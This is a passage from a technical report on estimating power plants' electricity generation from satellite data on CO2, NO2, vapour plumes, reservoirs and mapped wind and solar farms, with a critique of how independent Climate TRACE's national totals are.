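Both methods show when the plant is running well below its usual level. Within each method, every estimate for a day when output was below 3 GW is lower than every estimate for a day when it was above 3.2 GW. A change of a gigawatt or more at a plant like this would probably be visible after a few good satellite passes.

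The absolute level is less accurate. On the eight shared dates, the plume-fit estimates averaged 5.8 million tonnes a year too low, or about 560 MW (18%). The slice estimates averaged about 270 MW (9%) too low over their nine dates. Part of this shortfall may come from the emission factor, which Fuentes Andrade and colleagues assume is accurate to 6%.

Earlier work on American plants shows less sign of a shared bias. Nassar and colleagues report that over eight passes, single estimates differed from reported emissions by 15.1% on average, but the total differed by only 0.8%. Some of that close agreement was luck, because independent errors averaging 15% would typically leave the total off by about 7%.

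### Three days in June

The three consecutive passes in June 2021 show how much the apparent accuracy depends on the expected emissions used for comparison. In the slides for *Monitoring CO2 Emission Reductions from Space* (2022), Nassar and colleagues gave preliminary emission estimates of 101.1, 79.8 and 28.0 thousand tonnes a day and compared them with the emissions they expected from the plant's reported output. The next table gives the difference between estimated and expected emissions in the slides, in the final paper, and at an emission factor of 1.18 tonnes per MWh.

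| Date | Slides | Final paper | At 1.18 tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | +27% | +17% | −4% |
| 19 June | −1% | +8% | −31% |
| 20 June | −34% | −41% | −49% |

The near-perfect agreement on 19 June came from an emission factor that was too low. For the slides, the researchers assumed that the plant emitted its 2017 daily average, 103 thousand tonnes, while running at 4,755 MW, its output during the OCO-2 pass. That gives 0.90 tonnes per MWh. But all the plant's units were running during the pass, and its average output is much lower, about 3,700 MW in 2018, so its emissions during the pass would have been well above average.

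The final paper divides its average satellite estimate by the average reported output, which gives 0.99 tonnes per MWh. The estimates therefore match the expected figures on average by design, as the paper points out. The comparison still tests whether the estimates rise and fall with output, but it can't show whether they are all too low.

The paper's figures for 19 June also seem inconsistent. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues estimate carbon dioxide emissions at 26.4 million tonnes a year, compared with an expected 24.4 million. The expected figure fits an output of about 2,800 MW, but both the paper and the slides list output that day as about 3,700 MW. One of the tables probably contains an error.

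The 18 June estimate was initially too high because of the background. Air east of the plant had less CO2 than air to the west, and the plume was blowing north-west. When Nassar and colleagues used only background pixels to the west, the estimate dropped from 101.1 to 87.1 thousand tonnes a day, within 1% of the 86.3 they expected. An analyst without reported output would have had less reason to check the background that day. *Monitoring facility-scale CO2 emission changes from space* (2022), a later set of the team's slides, already suggested this explanation.

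The researchers' other choices also affected the results. Their preliminary slides included a pass on 8 April 2020 with an estimate 36% below the expected figure. They left it out of the paper because the wind was only 1.7 metres per second and had just changed direction, which are sound reasons to distrust a plume model. For the 20 June 2021 pass, they removed low-quality pixels, which they normally kept, and the estimate rose from 24 to 28 thousand tonnes a day. For the 17 April 2020 pass, they used only the plume beyond 8 km because the model fitted poorly closer to the plant. Each decision is defensible, but the researchers knew the plant's reported output. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues' automatic procedure is therefore the fairer guide to how well the method would work in a secretive country.

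The stated uncertainties also differ, averaging 12% for the plume fit and 22% for the slices. The larger figure is more believable. On 19 June, the two methods differed by about 60% on the same OCO-3 map, although the plume fit had a stated uncertainty of 4%. Nassar and colleagues also report that the median difference between estimated and expected emissions was 1.02 times the stated uncertainty. It would be about 0.67 times if the uncertainties were right and the errors were normally distributed, so the real errors were probably about one and a half times as large as stated.

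Turbulence is the main reason for the larger uncertainty. The published version of the slice paper, *Estimating localized CO2 emissions* (2024), reports that results from different slices of the same plume varied by 27 to 67% of the average. Even in simulations with perfectly known wind and CO2, slices 2 km wide vary by 20 to 30%, because eddies bunch the gas in some places and thin it in others.

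### Finding the plume with NO2

NO2 stands out much more clearly than CO2, so an analyst can find a CO2 plume more reliably by looking at NO2 first. Fuentes Andrade and colleagues used TROPOMI's NO2 data to outline the plume, then measured CO2 only inside that outline. They didn't use the amount of NO2, so errors in its chemistry or emission factor had little effect on the result.

TROPOMI and OCO-3 are on different spacecraft and may pass several hours apart, so the plume can move in between. The researchers accepted gaps of up to five hours and widened the outline more for longer gaps.

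With the outline, the correlation between the estimates and emissions calculated from reported output was 0.92. The correlation dropped to 0.26 when the researchers instead searched a wedge-shaped area downwind of the plant, because the wedge included patches of high CO2 unrelated to the plume. On 20 June 2021, when the plant was running at under 2 GW, the same procedure found no plume without the NO2 data.

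They also had to discard low-quality CO2 measurements. Keeping them lowered the correlation to 0.45, mainly because of an area of apparently high CO2 over the lignite mine next to the plant. The high readings there may be a retrieval error rather than real CO2. Many lignite plants stand next to their mines, so the problem could affect other sites, but nine passes over one plant are too few to tell.

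An analyst could also measure NO2 and CO2 on a few clear days, calculate the plant's own ratio of nitrogen oxides to CO2, and use it to estimate CO2 from the more frequent NO2 measurements for the rest of the year. This would avoid relying on a ratio from another country. But an error in the CO2 measurements on those days would carry over to the whole year, and the ratio would become inaccurate if the operator later changed the burners or catalysts.

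### Filling the gaps in a year

Between April 2020 and June 2022, OCO-3 tried to map Bełchatów 69 times. Fifteen maps had at least 1,000 usable pixels, but some of those missed the area just downwind of the plant. That left Nassar and colleagues with nine dates, about four a year. All nine were in April, June or October, so the estimates don't cover winter.

A plant's output on four days is a poor guide to its output over a year. If the passes are random samples, the error in the annual average is roughly

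annual error = √(m² + s²) ÷ √n

where m is the measurement error in one pass, s is how much the plant's output varies from pass to pass, and n is the number of passes. Nassar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of American plants, which found that 41 passes a year would be needed for an annual error of 10%, even if each pass had an error of only 10%. The formula gives that result if s is about 63%, which describes a plant that is often idle or running far from its average.

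| Usable passes a year | Perfect measurements | 10% error per pass | 22% error per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 32% | 33% |
| 18 | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| 41 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

More accurate measurements hardly help with such a plant, because almost all the error comes from not knowing how it ran between passes. For a steadier plant with an s of 20%, nine passes with an error of 22% each would be enough for an annual error of 10%. A plant that supplied a data centre around the clock might be that steady. But the analyst would need another source to confirm this, because a few similar estimates could also come from an irregular plant that happened to be running at each pass.

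The formula covers only random errors. More passes would not remove an underestimate like the one at Bełchatów, or the bias from never observing the plant at night.

Observations of vapour plumes or NO2 could fill some of the gaps in the CO2 data. At Bełchatów, an analyst could use frequent images of the vapour plumes to estimate how output changed over the year, and use the CO2 estimates to check the overall level. National electricity demand statistics would also fill the gaps, but the estimate would no longer be independent of the country's reporting.

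### Close-up images of single chimneys

The signal is much stronger close to the chimney, before the plume spreads out. If the example unit's plume is 200 metres wide, it adds 250 grams of CO2 per square metre, or about 16 ppm. That is 25 times the increase in the 5 km plume and about 4% of the background. Imaging spectrometers on aircraft and on satellites such as Italy's PRISMA have pixels a few metres to a few tens of metres across, small enough to separate one chimney's plume from another's.

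Such small pixels collect less light, and these instruments usually divide it into broader wavelength bands than OCO-3 does, so each measurement is much noisier. The wind is also harder to estimate near the chimney, where the exhaust is still rising and swirling.

Nassar and colleagues mention simulations suggesting that a satellite with pixels about 50 metres wide could measure smaller power plants. It would observe chosen sites rather than map the whole world. That would suit an analyst who already has a list of a country's plants, but not one looking for unlisted plants. Researchers can choose when to fly an aircraft and can sometimes fly it below the clouds, but a government that conceals its electricity use is unlikely to let them in.

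### Simulations of CO2M

The European Union's Copernicus Anthropogenic CO2 Monitoring mission (CO2M) should provide many more measurements. Its three planned satellites will each map a strip 250 km wide with pixels 2 km across. Each will measure CO2 and NO2 simultaneously, so analysts won't have to allow for the plume moving between passes. They will also carry an instrument that measures airborne particles, one of the main causes of false patterns in CO2 maps, and a camera to detect thin cloud. *Progress of CO2M implementation* (Durand, Ouslimani and colleagues, 2026) gives the required precision as better than 0.7 ppm for one measurement, which is about the same as the example unit's signal.

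According to Meijer and Lang (2026) in *CO2M*, three satellites will cover the globe every four days, but cloud and airborne particles will leave only about 20% of the measurements usable for CO2. At that rate, a typical site would get about 18 usable passes a year. Deserts would get more and cloudy regions fewer, and sites far from the equator would get extra passes where the satellites' imaging strips overlap.

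*Quantifying CO2 Emissions of Power Plants With CO2 and NO2 Imaging Satellites* (Kuhlmann, Henne and colleagues, 2021) tested the mission on simulated data. The researchers ran a detailed atmospheric model for 2015 over parts of Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic, generated the measurements CO2M would have made, and tried to recover the emissions of the 15 largest power plants from them. The plants emitted between 3.7 and 40.3 million tonnes a year, and the example unit at full output would be in the lower half.

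The error in a single estimate was between 39% and 150% for most plants and passes. This is much higher than the 22% at Bełchatów, partly because most of the plants were smaller. The simulation also included passes with complicated winds and overlapping plumes, whereas studies of real data tend to use the clearest cases. An analyst who wants enough passes to cover a year has to use less clear ones too.

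The annual errors were 23 to 119% with two satellites and 18 to 65% with three. About half the uncertainty came from changes in emissions between passes. Extrapolating to the rest of the world, Kuhlmann, Henne and colleagues estimated that two satellites could measure up to 300 sources with an error below 30%, and three satellites about 600. A 30% error for a 1 GW unit running all year is 2.6 TWh, about twice the typical error of the vapour plume method for a unit of that size. Unlike that method, CO2M can measure plants that have neither a cooling tower nor a wet scrubber.

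These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulated CO2 measurements had random noise but no systematic errors. In the model, emissions during the late-morning pass were about 20% above the annual average, so an analyst who treated that time as typical would overestimate annual generation by that much. On a grid with a lot of solar power, the estimate would probably be too low.

Annual estimates of nitrogen oxides were more accurate, with uncertainties of 13 to 52% using three satellites. Converting them to CO2 would add the uncertainty in the ratio between the two gases, which varied almost twofold among the 15 plants. The researchers found that CO2M's own measurements would not determine this ratio well enough to make the conversion clearly worthwhile.

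### Machine-learning estimates

Some researchers train neural networks to estimate emissions from maps of CO2, NO2 and wind, without fitting a plume or choosing slices. Deb and Das (2025), in *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data*, tested a network on the same kind of simulated images and on satellite data for 71 plants in Saudi Arabia. Its median error was 14% on the simulated images and 47% on the satellite data, compared with 16% and about 75% for an older network.

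The Saudi results are hard to interpret because the researchers had no measured emissions to compare with. They took published estimates of each plant's annual emissions and divided them into daily values using energy production, weather and gas data. They also used another machine-learning model to fill gaps in the satellite CO2 maps, so much of the input was estimated. A network trained this way could reproduce errors in the published figures.

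When Deb and Das combined the two datasets, the network explained 86% of the variation in emissions, up from 42% on the simulated images and 22% on the satellite data, but the median error was still 38%. Most of the gain in explained variation probably came from mixing large European plants with much smaller Saudi ones, because a network that only recognised which group a plant belonged to would explain much of the variation in the combined data.

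### Satellites in orbit and under construction

In 2025, the US administration proposed ending the OCO-2 and OCO-3 missions. According to PBS's *Trump moves to end NASA missions measuring carbon dioxide and plant health*, a House bill would have ended them and a Senate version would have kept them. Both now seem likely to continue, since Caltech (2026) announced in August that NASA had selected it to operate them. On 1 December, Caltech announced a new centre to turn their data into products for scientists and other users. However, OCO-3 can't outlast the International Space Station, and Jucks reported in a 2025 presentation that the budget proposal to end the two missions also called for ending the station's operations as soon as possible.

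Japan launched GOSAT-GW on 29 June 2025 and began regular operations that October, according to NIES's *GOSAT-GW One year on* (2026). Like CO2M, it measures CO2 and NO2. On request, it can map an area 90 km across with pixels about 1 km wide. In mid-2026, Tanimoto listed it as still in its initial calibration phase. Japan's Ministry of the Environment plans to release the satellite's CO2 and NO2 data in spring 2027.

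In an earlier presentation, Tanimoto gave its target as power plants emitting more than 6.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year. At 0.9 tonnes per MWh, a plant emitting that much would have an average output of about 0.8 GW. The example unit would exceed the threshold if it ran at full output all year, but would fall below it at a capacity factor of 0.6.

CO2M is still under construction. In 2021 the plan was to launch the first satellite in 2025, but ESA now expects to launch it in late 2027. WMO's *Satellite* database entry, updated in October 2026, lists 2027 or later. Meijer and Lang reported in June 2026 that engineers were aligning the main instrument for the first satellite and assembling the one for the second, while parts for the third were still arriving.

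## Gas, nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants

The methods described so far work best on coal plants, but a national total requires an estimate for every source of electricity. For most other sources, satellites show what a country has built more reliably than how much electricity it generates.

### Gas

Gas plants are the hardest large plants to monitor, and AI companies are building a lot of them. In *Betting big on data centers*, Martos (2026) counted almost 252 GW of gas capacity in development in the United States, more than a third of it to power data centres on-site. Qiang and colleagues report that the capacity planned for data centres nearly doubled to 189 GW in the first half of 2026.

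A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. It turns about 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so a 1 GW plant emits about 370 tonnes of CO2 an hour, compared with 900 for the example coal unit. In the same wind, its plume would add about 0.25 ppm to the CO2 column, a quarter of the noise in a single measurement. Even if it ran all year, it would emit less than the smallest plant in the CO2M simulations. Its condenser releases roughly 0.5 GW of heat, compared with 1.3 GW at the coal unit.

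A simple-cycle plant has no steam turbine, so it has no condenser or cooling tower. Its waste heat leaves in the exhaust, which rarely forms a visible cloud except in cold weather.

Some combined-cycle plants have natural draft towers. The models in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* produce estimates for any plant of at least 50 MW with such a tower, whatever its fuel. But nearly all the plants used to test the models burn mostly coal, so the models' accuracy for gas is unknown. The models could well underestimate gas plants, because about two thirds of a combined-cycle plant's electricity comes from the gas turbine, which adds nothing to the tower's plume.

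Nitrogen dioxide is of little use for estimating the output of a gas plant with catalysts. At 0.04 kg of nitrogen oxides per MWh, the figure Qiang and colleagues use, a 1 GW gas plant emits 40 kg an hour, less than a tenth of the coal unit's 500 kg. The Tennessee Valley Authority runs a combined-cycle plant 1.5 km from the Colossus 2 turbines in Southaven, and Gauld and colleagues report that it emitted only about 21 kg an hour on average. Qiang and colleagues calculated that this plant and a second plant 14 km away would have needed to emit about 75 times as much to cause the rise in NO2 around the turbines. The satellites that detected the temporary turbines therefore could not have measured the nearby gas plant's output.

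NO2 gives only a rough indication of a plant's size, even when its turbines have no catalysts. Qiang and colleagues compared the NO2 column within 5 km of the site with the column 10 to 20 km away. The difference grew by 0.16 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre for each 100 MW of turbines without catalysts, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.26. The average increase from April to July was 1.10 in the same units. That implies about 690 MW, with a range of 420 MW to 2.2 GW.

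This relationship also describes installed capacity, not output. The increase in August and September was 2.4 times as large as in spring and early summer, although the fleet had already reached about 1.8 GW in July. Wildfire smoke explains part of the jump, and longer running hours or calmer weather may explain the rest. From April to July, periods with winds below 3 metres per second made up 37% of the observations but accounted for about three quarters of the increase.

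NO2 is more useful for finding a large plant that isn't on any list. Qiang and colleagues searched the contiguous United States for persistent NO2 increases without specifying where to look, and in late summer Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. But the increase around Southaven stayed small while the fleet there was below 0.7 GW.

Gas plants can also start and stop within a day. A plant that runs at full output for six hours every evening has a capacity factor of 0.25, but would look idle in every morning image. Sharp thermal images taken at night could show which chimneys are hot. At a site with dozens of small turbines, counting the hot chimneys might give a fair estimate of output at that moment.

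### Nuclear

Reactors emit no combustion gases, but they release more waste heat than coal plants. At 35% efficiency, a 1 GW reactor releases about 1.9 GW of heat, nearly all of it through the condenser. Most operators run their reactors at full output whenever they can, because fuel is a small part of the cost. An analyst can therefore estimate a reactor's generation fairly closely from when it was running.

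A 1 GW reactor that shuts down for 35 days every 18 months to refuel can run about 94% of the time. Missing one shutdown would cause an error of 0.84 TWh. If the analyst has a clear image every five days and places each change halfway between two images, the estimated length of the shutdown is off by at most five days, or 0.12 TWh. That error is a tenth of the typical annual error for a coal plant of the same size in the plume tests, but those tests did not include reactors, and clouds would often leave longer gaps between images.

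At a plant with one or more cooling towers for each reactor, the plumes show which reactors are running. Elsewhere the analyst can look for warm water in thermal images, but several reactors may share one outlet, in which case the warm water doesn't show which of them are running.

The assumption of full output fails in some countries. French operators, for example, reduce output when demand is low. Reactors of the Canadian CANDU design refuel while running. Other reactors shut down to refuel, and because each load of fuel can produce only a limited amount of energy, an unusually long gap between shutdowns may mean that the reactor ran at reduced power.

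### Hydropower

A hydroelectric plant's output depends on how much water passes through its turbines and how far the water falls. *PowNet* (2019), a model of power systems that includes Cambodia's dams, uses the standard formula:

power = η × ρ × g × Q × H

- η is the efficiency of the turbines, usually around 0.9.
- ρ is the density of water, 1,000 kg per cubic metre.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
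- Q is the flow through the turbines, in cubic metres per second.
- H is the height the water falls, in metres.

With a fall of 100 metres, it takes about 1,130 cubic metres of water a second to produce 1 GW.

Satellites can measure the height of the reservoir's surface, but not the flow. Radar altimeters time the echo of a pulse from the water, typically every ten days or so, and optical images show the reservoir's area. The change in level multiplied by the area gives the change in stored water. The analyst then calculates the flow out of the reservoir:

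outflow = inflow + rain − evaporation − increase in storage

The inflow is the main source of error. For a reservoir covering 100 km², an error of 10 cm in the measured change in level over ten days changes the example plant's estimated output by 10 MW, while a 10% error in the inflow changes it by 100 MW. *PowNet* estimates inflow by multiplying rainfall by the area that drains into the reservoir and by the fraction expected to run off. More detailed models simulate soil, groundwater and river channels.

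At Ertan and Jinping I, two large reservoirs on China's Yalong River, errors grew at each step from stored water to outflow to electricity production. Satellite measurements reproduced 97% and 99% of the variation in stored water, respectively, and estimates explained 83% and 80% of the variation in outflow. Simulations explained about 40% to 75% of the variation in daily electricity production, depending on the assumed operating rules. A simulation that explains 65% of the variation has a typical daily error about 60% as large as the error from always guessing the average.

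These results also relied on years of river gauge measurements, which researchers used to tune the inflow model, and on the reservoirs' official storage limits. When Jinping I began operating upstream, three of the four sets of operating rules became much less accurate at Ertan because they no longer suited the changed flow. *Estimating the Impacts of Ungauged Reservoirs Using Publicly Available Streamflow Simulations* applied a similar combination of images and simulated river flow to the Hwanggang Dam in North Korea, where such ground data are much harder to get.

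Reservoir storage matters less for annual hydropower totals than for monthly ones, because many reservoirs end the year near the level where they started. *Monthly hydropower prediction at plant scale in data-scarce regions* used capacity, river flow and reservoir area to predict monthly generation, but left reservoir area out of the final annual model.

Run-of-river plants store little or no water, so the water level behind them stays nearly constant whether they generate a lot or a little. The analyst must therefore rely entirely on simulated river flow.

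Spilled water complicates output estimates at every type of dam. Operators release water through spillways when the river carries more than the turbines can use, or when nobody needs the electricity. The calculation above gives total outflow, which includes this water. An analyst can subtract any flow above the turbines' maximum, but cannot tell whether a smaller flow went through the turbines or around them. An image may show white water below an open spillway at one moment, but not how long the gates stayed open. A state could also report water as spilled when it had generated electricity for a hidden load.

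Pumped storage plants consume more electricity than they produce. They pump water uphill when electricity is plentiful and generate when it is scarce, so an estimate based only on the water flowing down would overstate the country's supply. REN21, a network that tracks renewable energy, lists 58.69 GW of pumped storage in China alone.

### Mapping wind and solar plants

Wind turbines and solar panels give off no plume or exhaust, so analysts first estimate their capacity from satellite images. In *Global Renewables Watch*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find both in PlanetScope images with pixels 4.7 metres wide. They mapped 375,197 onshore turbines and 86,410 solar installations as of mid-2024. They also ran the networks on quarterly images going back to late 2017 to estimate when each site appeared.

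To estimate capacity, the researchers assumed 3 MW for each wind turbine. For solar, they assumed 51.5 MW per square kilometre of panels at sites built before 2019, rising to 65.9 MW at sites built from 2022. They compared the totals with 2023 figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). They did the same for Satlas, another map made from satellite images, and OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain.

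| Map | Solar capacity compared with IRENA, GW | Onshore wind capacity compared with IRENA, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Global Renewables Watch | −574.5 | +181.4 |
| Satlas | −767.7 | +51.2 |
| OpenStreetMap | −805.4 | +188.4 |

The solar shortfall is about 40% of IRENA's total of roughly 1,400 GW. Much of it is probably rooftop solar, because Robinson and colleagues looked only for installations larger than 10,000 square metres, or about 0.7 MW. In tests on separate labelled images, their method found 80% of the panel area but only 20% of the installations, so it evidently misses many small sites. False positives made up 42% of the area it identified as panels.

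For wind, the error comes mainly from the assumed turbine size. *Towards a global dynamic wind atlas* (Gruber, Regner and colleagues, 2020) used an inventory of 63,002 American turbines totalling 108.3 GW, an average of 1.7 MW each. At 3 MW per turbine, the same fleet would appear to total 189 GW. An analyst could reduce this error by measuring each rotor in sharper images. This would also help where an owner has replaced old turbines with larger ones, which a simple count would miss.

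Across countries, the estimates explain 96% of the variation in IRENA's solar figures and 93% of the variation in its onshore wind figures. These percentages are high partly because countries differ so much in size, so the estimate for any one country could still be off by more than a few percent. IRENA also gets much of its data from governments, so the map could be more accurate than IRENA's figures for a country that understates its capacity.

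### From weather to generation

The second step is to estimate how much the mapped plants produced in the actual weather. Gruber and colleagues did this for wind farms using two reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a forecasting model. They took the wind speed from the reanalysis and scaled it to the height of the turbine's hub:

wind speed at hub = wind speed at reference height × (hub height ÷ reference height)^α

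The wind shear exponent, α, was calculated from the difference in wind speed between two heights. A power curve then converted the wind speed into output for a turbine with a given rotor size and capacity. Below full output, a turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a 5% error in speed causes an error of about 16% in power.

They compared the results with metered generation in Brazil, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States, using 218 datasets covering anything from a single wind farm to a whole country.

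| Reanalysis | Median correlation | Median RMSE, capacity factor | Median bias, capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 (European) | 0.82 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| MERRA-2 (NASA) | 0.77 | 0.19 | +0.09 |

Monthly estimates were much more accurate than hourly ones, but the bias matters more for an annual total. A bias of −0.05 in capacity factor equals 0.44 TWh a year for each gigawatt of wind capacity, or about 14% of the output of a fleet with a capacity factor of 0.35. Combining wind farms across a very large area gave clearly better estimates than combining them across a very small one, but smaller increases in area gave no clear improvement, so neighbouring farms probably share much of the error.

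Modellers often remove such biases by adjusting the wind speeds until the results match metered generation, but this is impossible for a country that publishes no generation data. Gruber and colleagues instead tried to correct the biases with the Global Wind Atlas, which maps average wind speeds in 250-metre cells. Version 2 of the atlas made little difference, and version 3 made the errors larger.

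The real errors may also be larger than these tests show. The model does not account for maintenance or for turbines slowing the wind that reaches others. At 28 Brazilian wind farms, the researchers removed periods of more than 180 hours with no output because they could not tell faulty records from real shutdowns. That is reasonable for comparing weather data, but if some were real shutdowns, the tests leave out errors that an analyst without meter readings would still make.

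Analysts estimate a solar plant's output by multiplying its capacity by the strength of the sunlight and an allowance for losses. Weather satellites observe clouds directly, so analysts can probably reconstruct sunlight more reliably than the wind at a turbine's hub. They still have to work out the panels' angle, whether the panels turn to follow the sun, and how much dust or snow covers them.

### Curtailment

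Operators sometimes curtail wind and solar plants, or reduce their output, usually because power lines are at capacity or supply exceeds demand. A solar farm looks the same from orbit whether its electronics deliver all the available power or none of it. A wind turbine can keep turning at reduced output, and one that has stopped may be curtailed, be broken or lack enough wind.

Weather models calculate what wind and solar plants could have produced, so they count curtailed electricity as generation. If a country's plants could produce 200 TWh a year and operators curtail 5%, the estimate is 10 TWh too high. That is more than a 1 GW load consumes in a year, so an analyst could mistake ordinary curtailment for hidden consumption.

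A state could also supply a data centre from a wind farm and record the electricity as curtailed. To distinguish this from real curtailment, the analyst would need the grid operator's curtailment figures, which may be no more trustworthy than its generation figures.

### Statistical estimates for the remaining plants

Where no satellite signal is usable, researchers use statistical models instead. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation, developed a widely used set for its Global Power Plant Database. WRI's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database* describes separate models for wind, solar, hydro and gas plants. The models combine regression with machine learning to estimate a plant's annual generation from details such as its size and fuel, and from the country's average generation per megawatt for that fuel.

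WRI calculates that average from the country's total generation and total capacity for each fuel. WRI's estimates, like others built on national averages, therefore can't reveal generation that a state left out of its figures.

WRI found that separate models for each fuel improved the estimates for wind, solar and hydro plants. They also improved the estimates for gas plants, but the error remained high, especially for smaller plants. The Center for Global Development had earlier built a similar database, CARMA, and estimated that its annual generation figures were within 20% of the true value for only 45% of plants.

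*Global near-real-time daily emissions of atmospheric pollutants from power plants* (2026) uses a simpler rule, dividing national emissions among plants in proportion to their capacity. Climate TRACE assigns national average capacity factors to the fuel-burning plants it can't observe. In *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, Climate TRACE's emissions estimates were within 20% of the reference estimate for only 151 of 1,726 such American plants.

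### How much of China's electricity each method covers

China generated about 10,090 TWh of electricity in 2024, including 1,423.9 TWh from hydropower, according to official statistics reported by REN21. The table gives approximate shares.

| Source | Share of generation, 2024 | Main evidence from satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 57% | Vapour plumes, waste heat, NO2 and CO2 |
| Hydro | 14% | Reservoir levels, with modelled river flow |
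| Wind | 10% | Mapped turbines, with modelled output |
| Solar | 8% | Mapped panels, with modelled output |
| Nuclear | 4% | Whether each reactor is running |
| Gas | 3% | Little, so mostly statistical estimates |
| Biomass, waste and other | 4% | Little, so mostly statistical estimates |

Satellites could therefore observe signs of operation at plants that supply at most 61% of China's electricity. The actual share is lower because some coal plants are too small, too close to other sources or too often under cloud for satellites to observe. Estimates for another 32% depend on models of rivers and weather, and that share has grown since 2024 as China has added wind and solar plants. About two fifths of China's solar capacity is in distributed systems, many of them on roofs too small to appear on the global maps. Estimates for the remaining 7% depend mostly on national statistics.

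Coverage would be much worse in a country that relies on gas. Iran, for instance, generates roughly four fifths of its electricity from it.

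## How Climate TRACE builds a national total, and how independent it is

Climate TRACE, the coalition that developed the plume models, publishes emissions estimates for individual power plants worldwide. Most are based on estimates of the plants' generation, so the coalition's files contain both. Its *Data Licensing, Schema, and Citation Guide* (2026) lists capacity, capacity factor, generation (called "activity") and emission factor among the fields for each plant.

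The country files give only emissions, so an analyst who wants a country's electricity output has to add up the output of its individual plants. That sum leaves out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power because the plant inventory covers only plants that burn fuel.

### From a plant list to a national figure

The coalition starts with a list of plants. No existing list had everything the plume models needed, so *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* merged several. For American plants it mainly used data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Elsewhere it combined WRI's database, Global Energy Monitor's trackers and a commercial database from S&P Global, which supplied data on cooling types and pollution controls. Where the lists disagreed, it checked press announcements and newspaper articles about the plant.

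Climate TRACE then estimates each plant's capacity factor, from its vapour plumes if possible. In 2024, the plume method covered 1,042 plants in 41 countries. These plants were 3% of the world's total and emitted about 32% of the CO2 from plants that burn fuel. By 2026, according to Lancellotti and colleagues, coverage had risen to 4% of plants and about 43% of the CO2. Their version of the method can also use mechanical draft towers, which the 2024 models did not cover. This probably explains part of the increase, but the 2024 accuracy tests provide little evidence of how well the method works on such towers.

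Plants with visible plumes account for a smaller share of electricity than of power-sector CO2, because most of them burn coal. Lancellotti and colleagues put emissions from electricity generation at 17.6% of the global total in 2024, or about 13.4 billion tonnes. At 0.9 tonnes per MWh, 43% of those emissions corresponds to about 6,400 TWh, roughly a fifth of the world's electricity.

New plants may be missing from that fifth. The 2024 tower models ran only on plants that met the size and cooling criteria in every year from 2015 to 2022. On a strict reading, this rule would exclude a plant that opened in 2018, even if it had a large cooling tower. It would also exclude a new plant that a state built to power a new data centre.

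Climate TRACE assigns plants without a plume estimate the average capacity factor for their fuel and country. It converts generation to CO2 with an emission factor for the fuel and turbine type, adjusted for each country's typical efficiency and fuel quality.

Climate TRACE updates its data every month with a two-month lag, but not every monthly figure is a new observation. Lancellotti and colleagues explain that the coalition splits annual figures into months using typical seasonal patterns from EDGAR, the global emissions database. If a plant's latest months are missing, it reuses the figure for the same month of an earlier year. A reused figure would not reflect a load that started up in between.

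### Where each input comes from

The national averages are the least independent input. In the 2024 paper, they are calculated from annual generation and capacity figures published by the EIA and by Ember, an energy think tank. Global Energy Monitor's *MBERs methodology*, which describes a related Climate TRACE dataset, lists the same two sources. Ember's main sources for generation, according to its *Electricity Data Methodology*, are Eurostat, the European grid operators' association, the Energy Institute and the EIA. Most of these figures originally come from governments and utilities.

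| Input | Origin | What remains without the country's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Plant list and capacity | Government, company and commercial data, partly checked against maps | Plants visible in images, with capacity estimated from their equipment |
| Plume models | Reported generation in the United States, Europe and Australia | Everything |
| Capacity factors of other plants | National generation and capacity statistics | Only averages borrowed from other countries |
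| Emission factors | Base values, partly from American data, with an adjustment for each country | The base values |

The adjustment to the emission factor probably relies on international energy statistics too, although it affects only the CO2 estimates.

Average capacity factors from other countries are a poor substitute for national ones. Suppose a country has 50 GW of coal plants without visible plumes, and they run at a capacity factor of 0.6. An analyst who assumes 0.5, the average for similar countries, will underestimate their generation by 44 TWh a year, which is what 5 GW of plants would generate running at full capacity all year.

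Keeping the national averages has a different drawback, because any false figure in the country's statistics carries over into the estimate. Suppose a country has 100 GW of coal capacity, half of it with cooling towers, and reports 516.8 TWh of coal generation, a capacity factor of 0.59. Its plants also generate an unreported 8.76 TWh for a hidden load of 1 GW. The next table assumes that the plume models are perfectly accurate for every tower and that both halves of the fleet would run at the same capacity factor without the hidden load.

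| Plants that supply the hidden load | Estimate for tower plants, TWh | Estimate for other plants, TWh | Excess over official total, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tower plants | 267.2 | 258.4 | 8.8 |
| Both groups equally | 262.8 | 258.4 | 4.4 |
| Only other plants | 258.4 | 258.4 | 0 |

The estimate for the other plants never changes, because it comes from the official figure. If the plants without towers supply the whole load, the estimate equals the false total.

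Climate TRACE blends plume estimates with national averages, which reduces the excess further. If it weighted the two equally, the 8.8 TWh in the first row would fall to 4.4 TWh.

A plant that the state has left out of its statistics may still be on Global Energy Monitor's list. Whether it raises the national estimate depends on which capacity figure the analyst uses to calculate the average capacity factor. If the inventory has 101 GW of coal capacity and the official figure is 100 GW, the extra gigawatt adds 5.2 TWh at the official capacity factor of 0.59. But if the analyst divides official generation by the inventory's 101 GW, the capacity factor falls slightly and the total still equals the official one. Ember's main sources for capacity include Global Energy Monitor, so this could happen in practice.

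The plume team reports that its earlier totals, which used national averages to fill the gaps, matched EDGAR very well. This only weakly confirms the totals, because EDGAR also depends on reported energy statistics.

A detailed dataset can rest on little satellite evidence, as it does for Iran. Lancellotti and colleagues point out that Iran's last submission to the UN climate convention dates from 2000, whereas Climate TRACE provides recent and detailed estimates. But Iran generates most of its electricity from gas, and few gas plants have a usable plume, so most of the plant estimates must come from national statistics that the EIA and Ember have collected.

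### When the official total is higher

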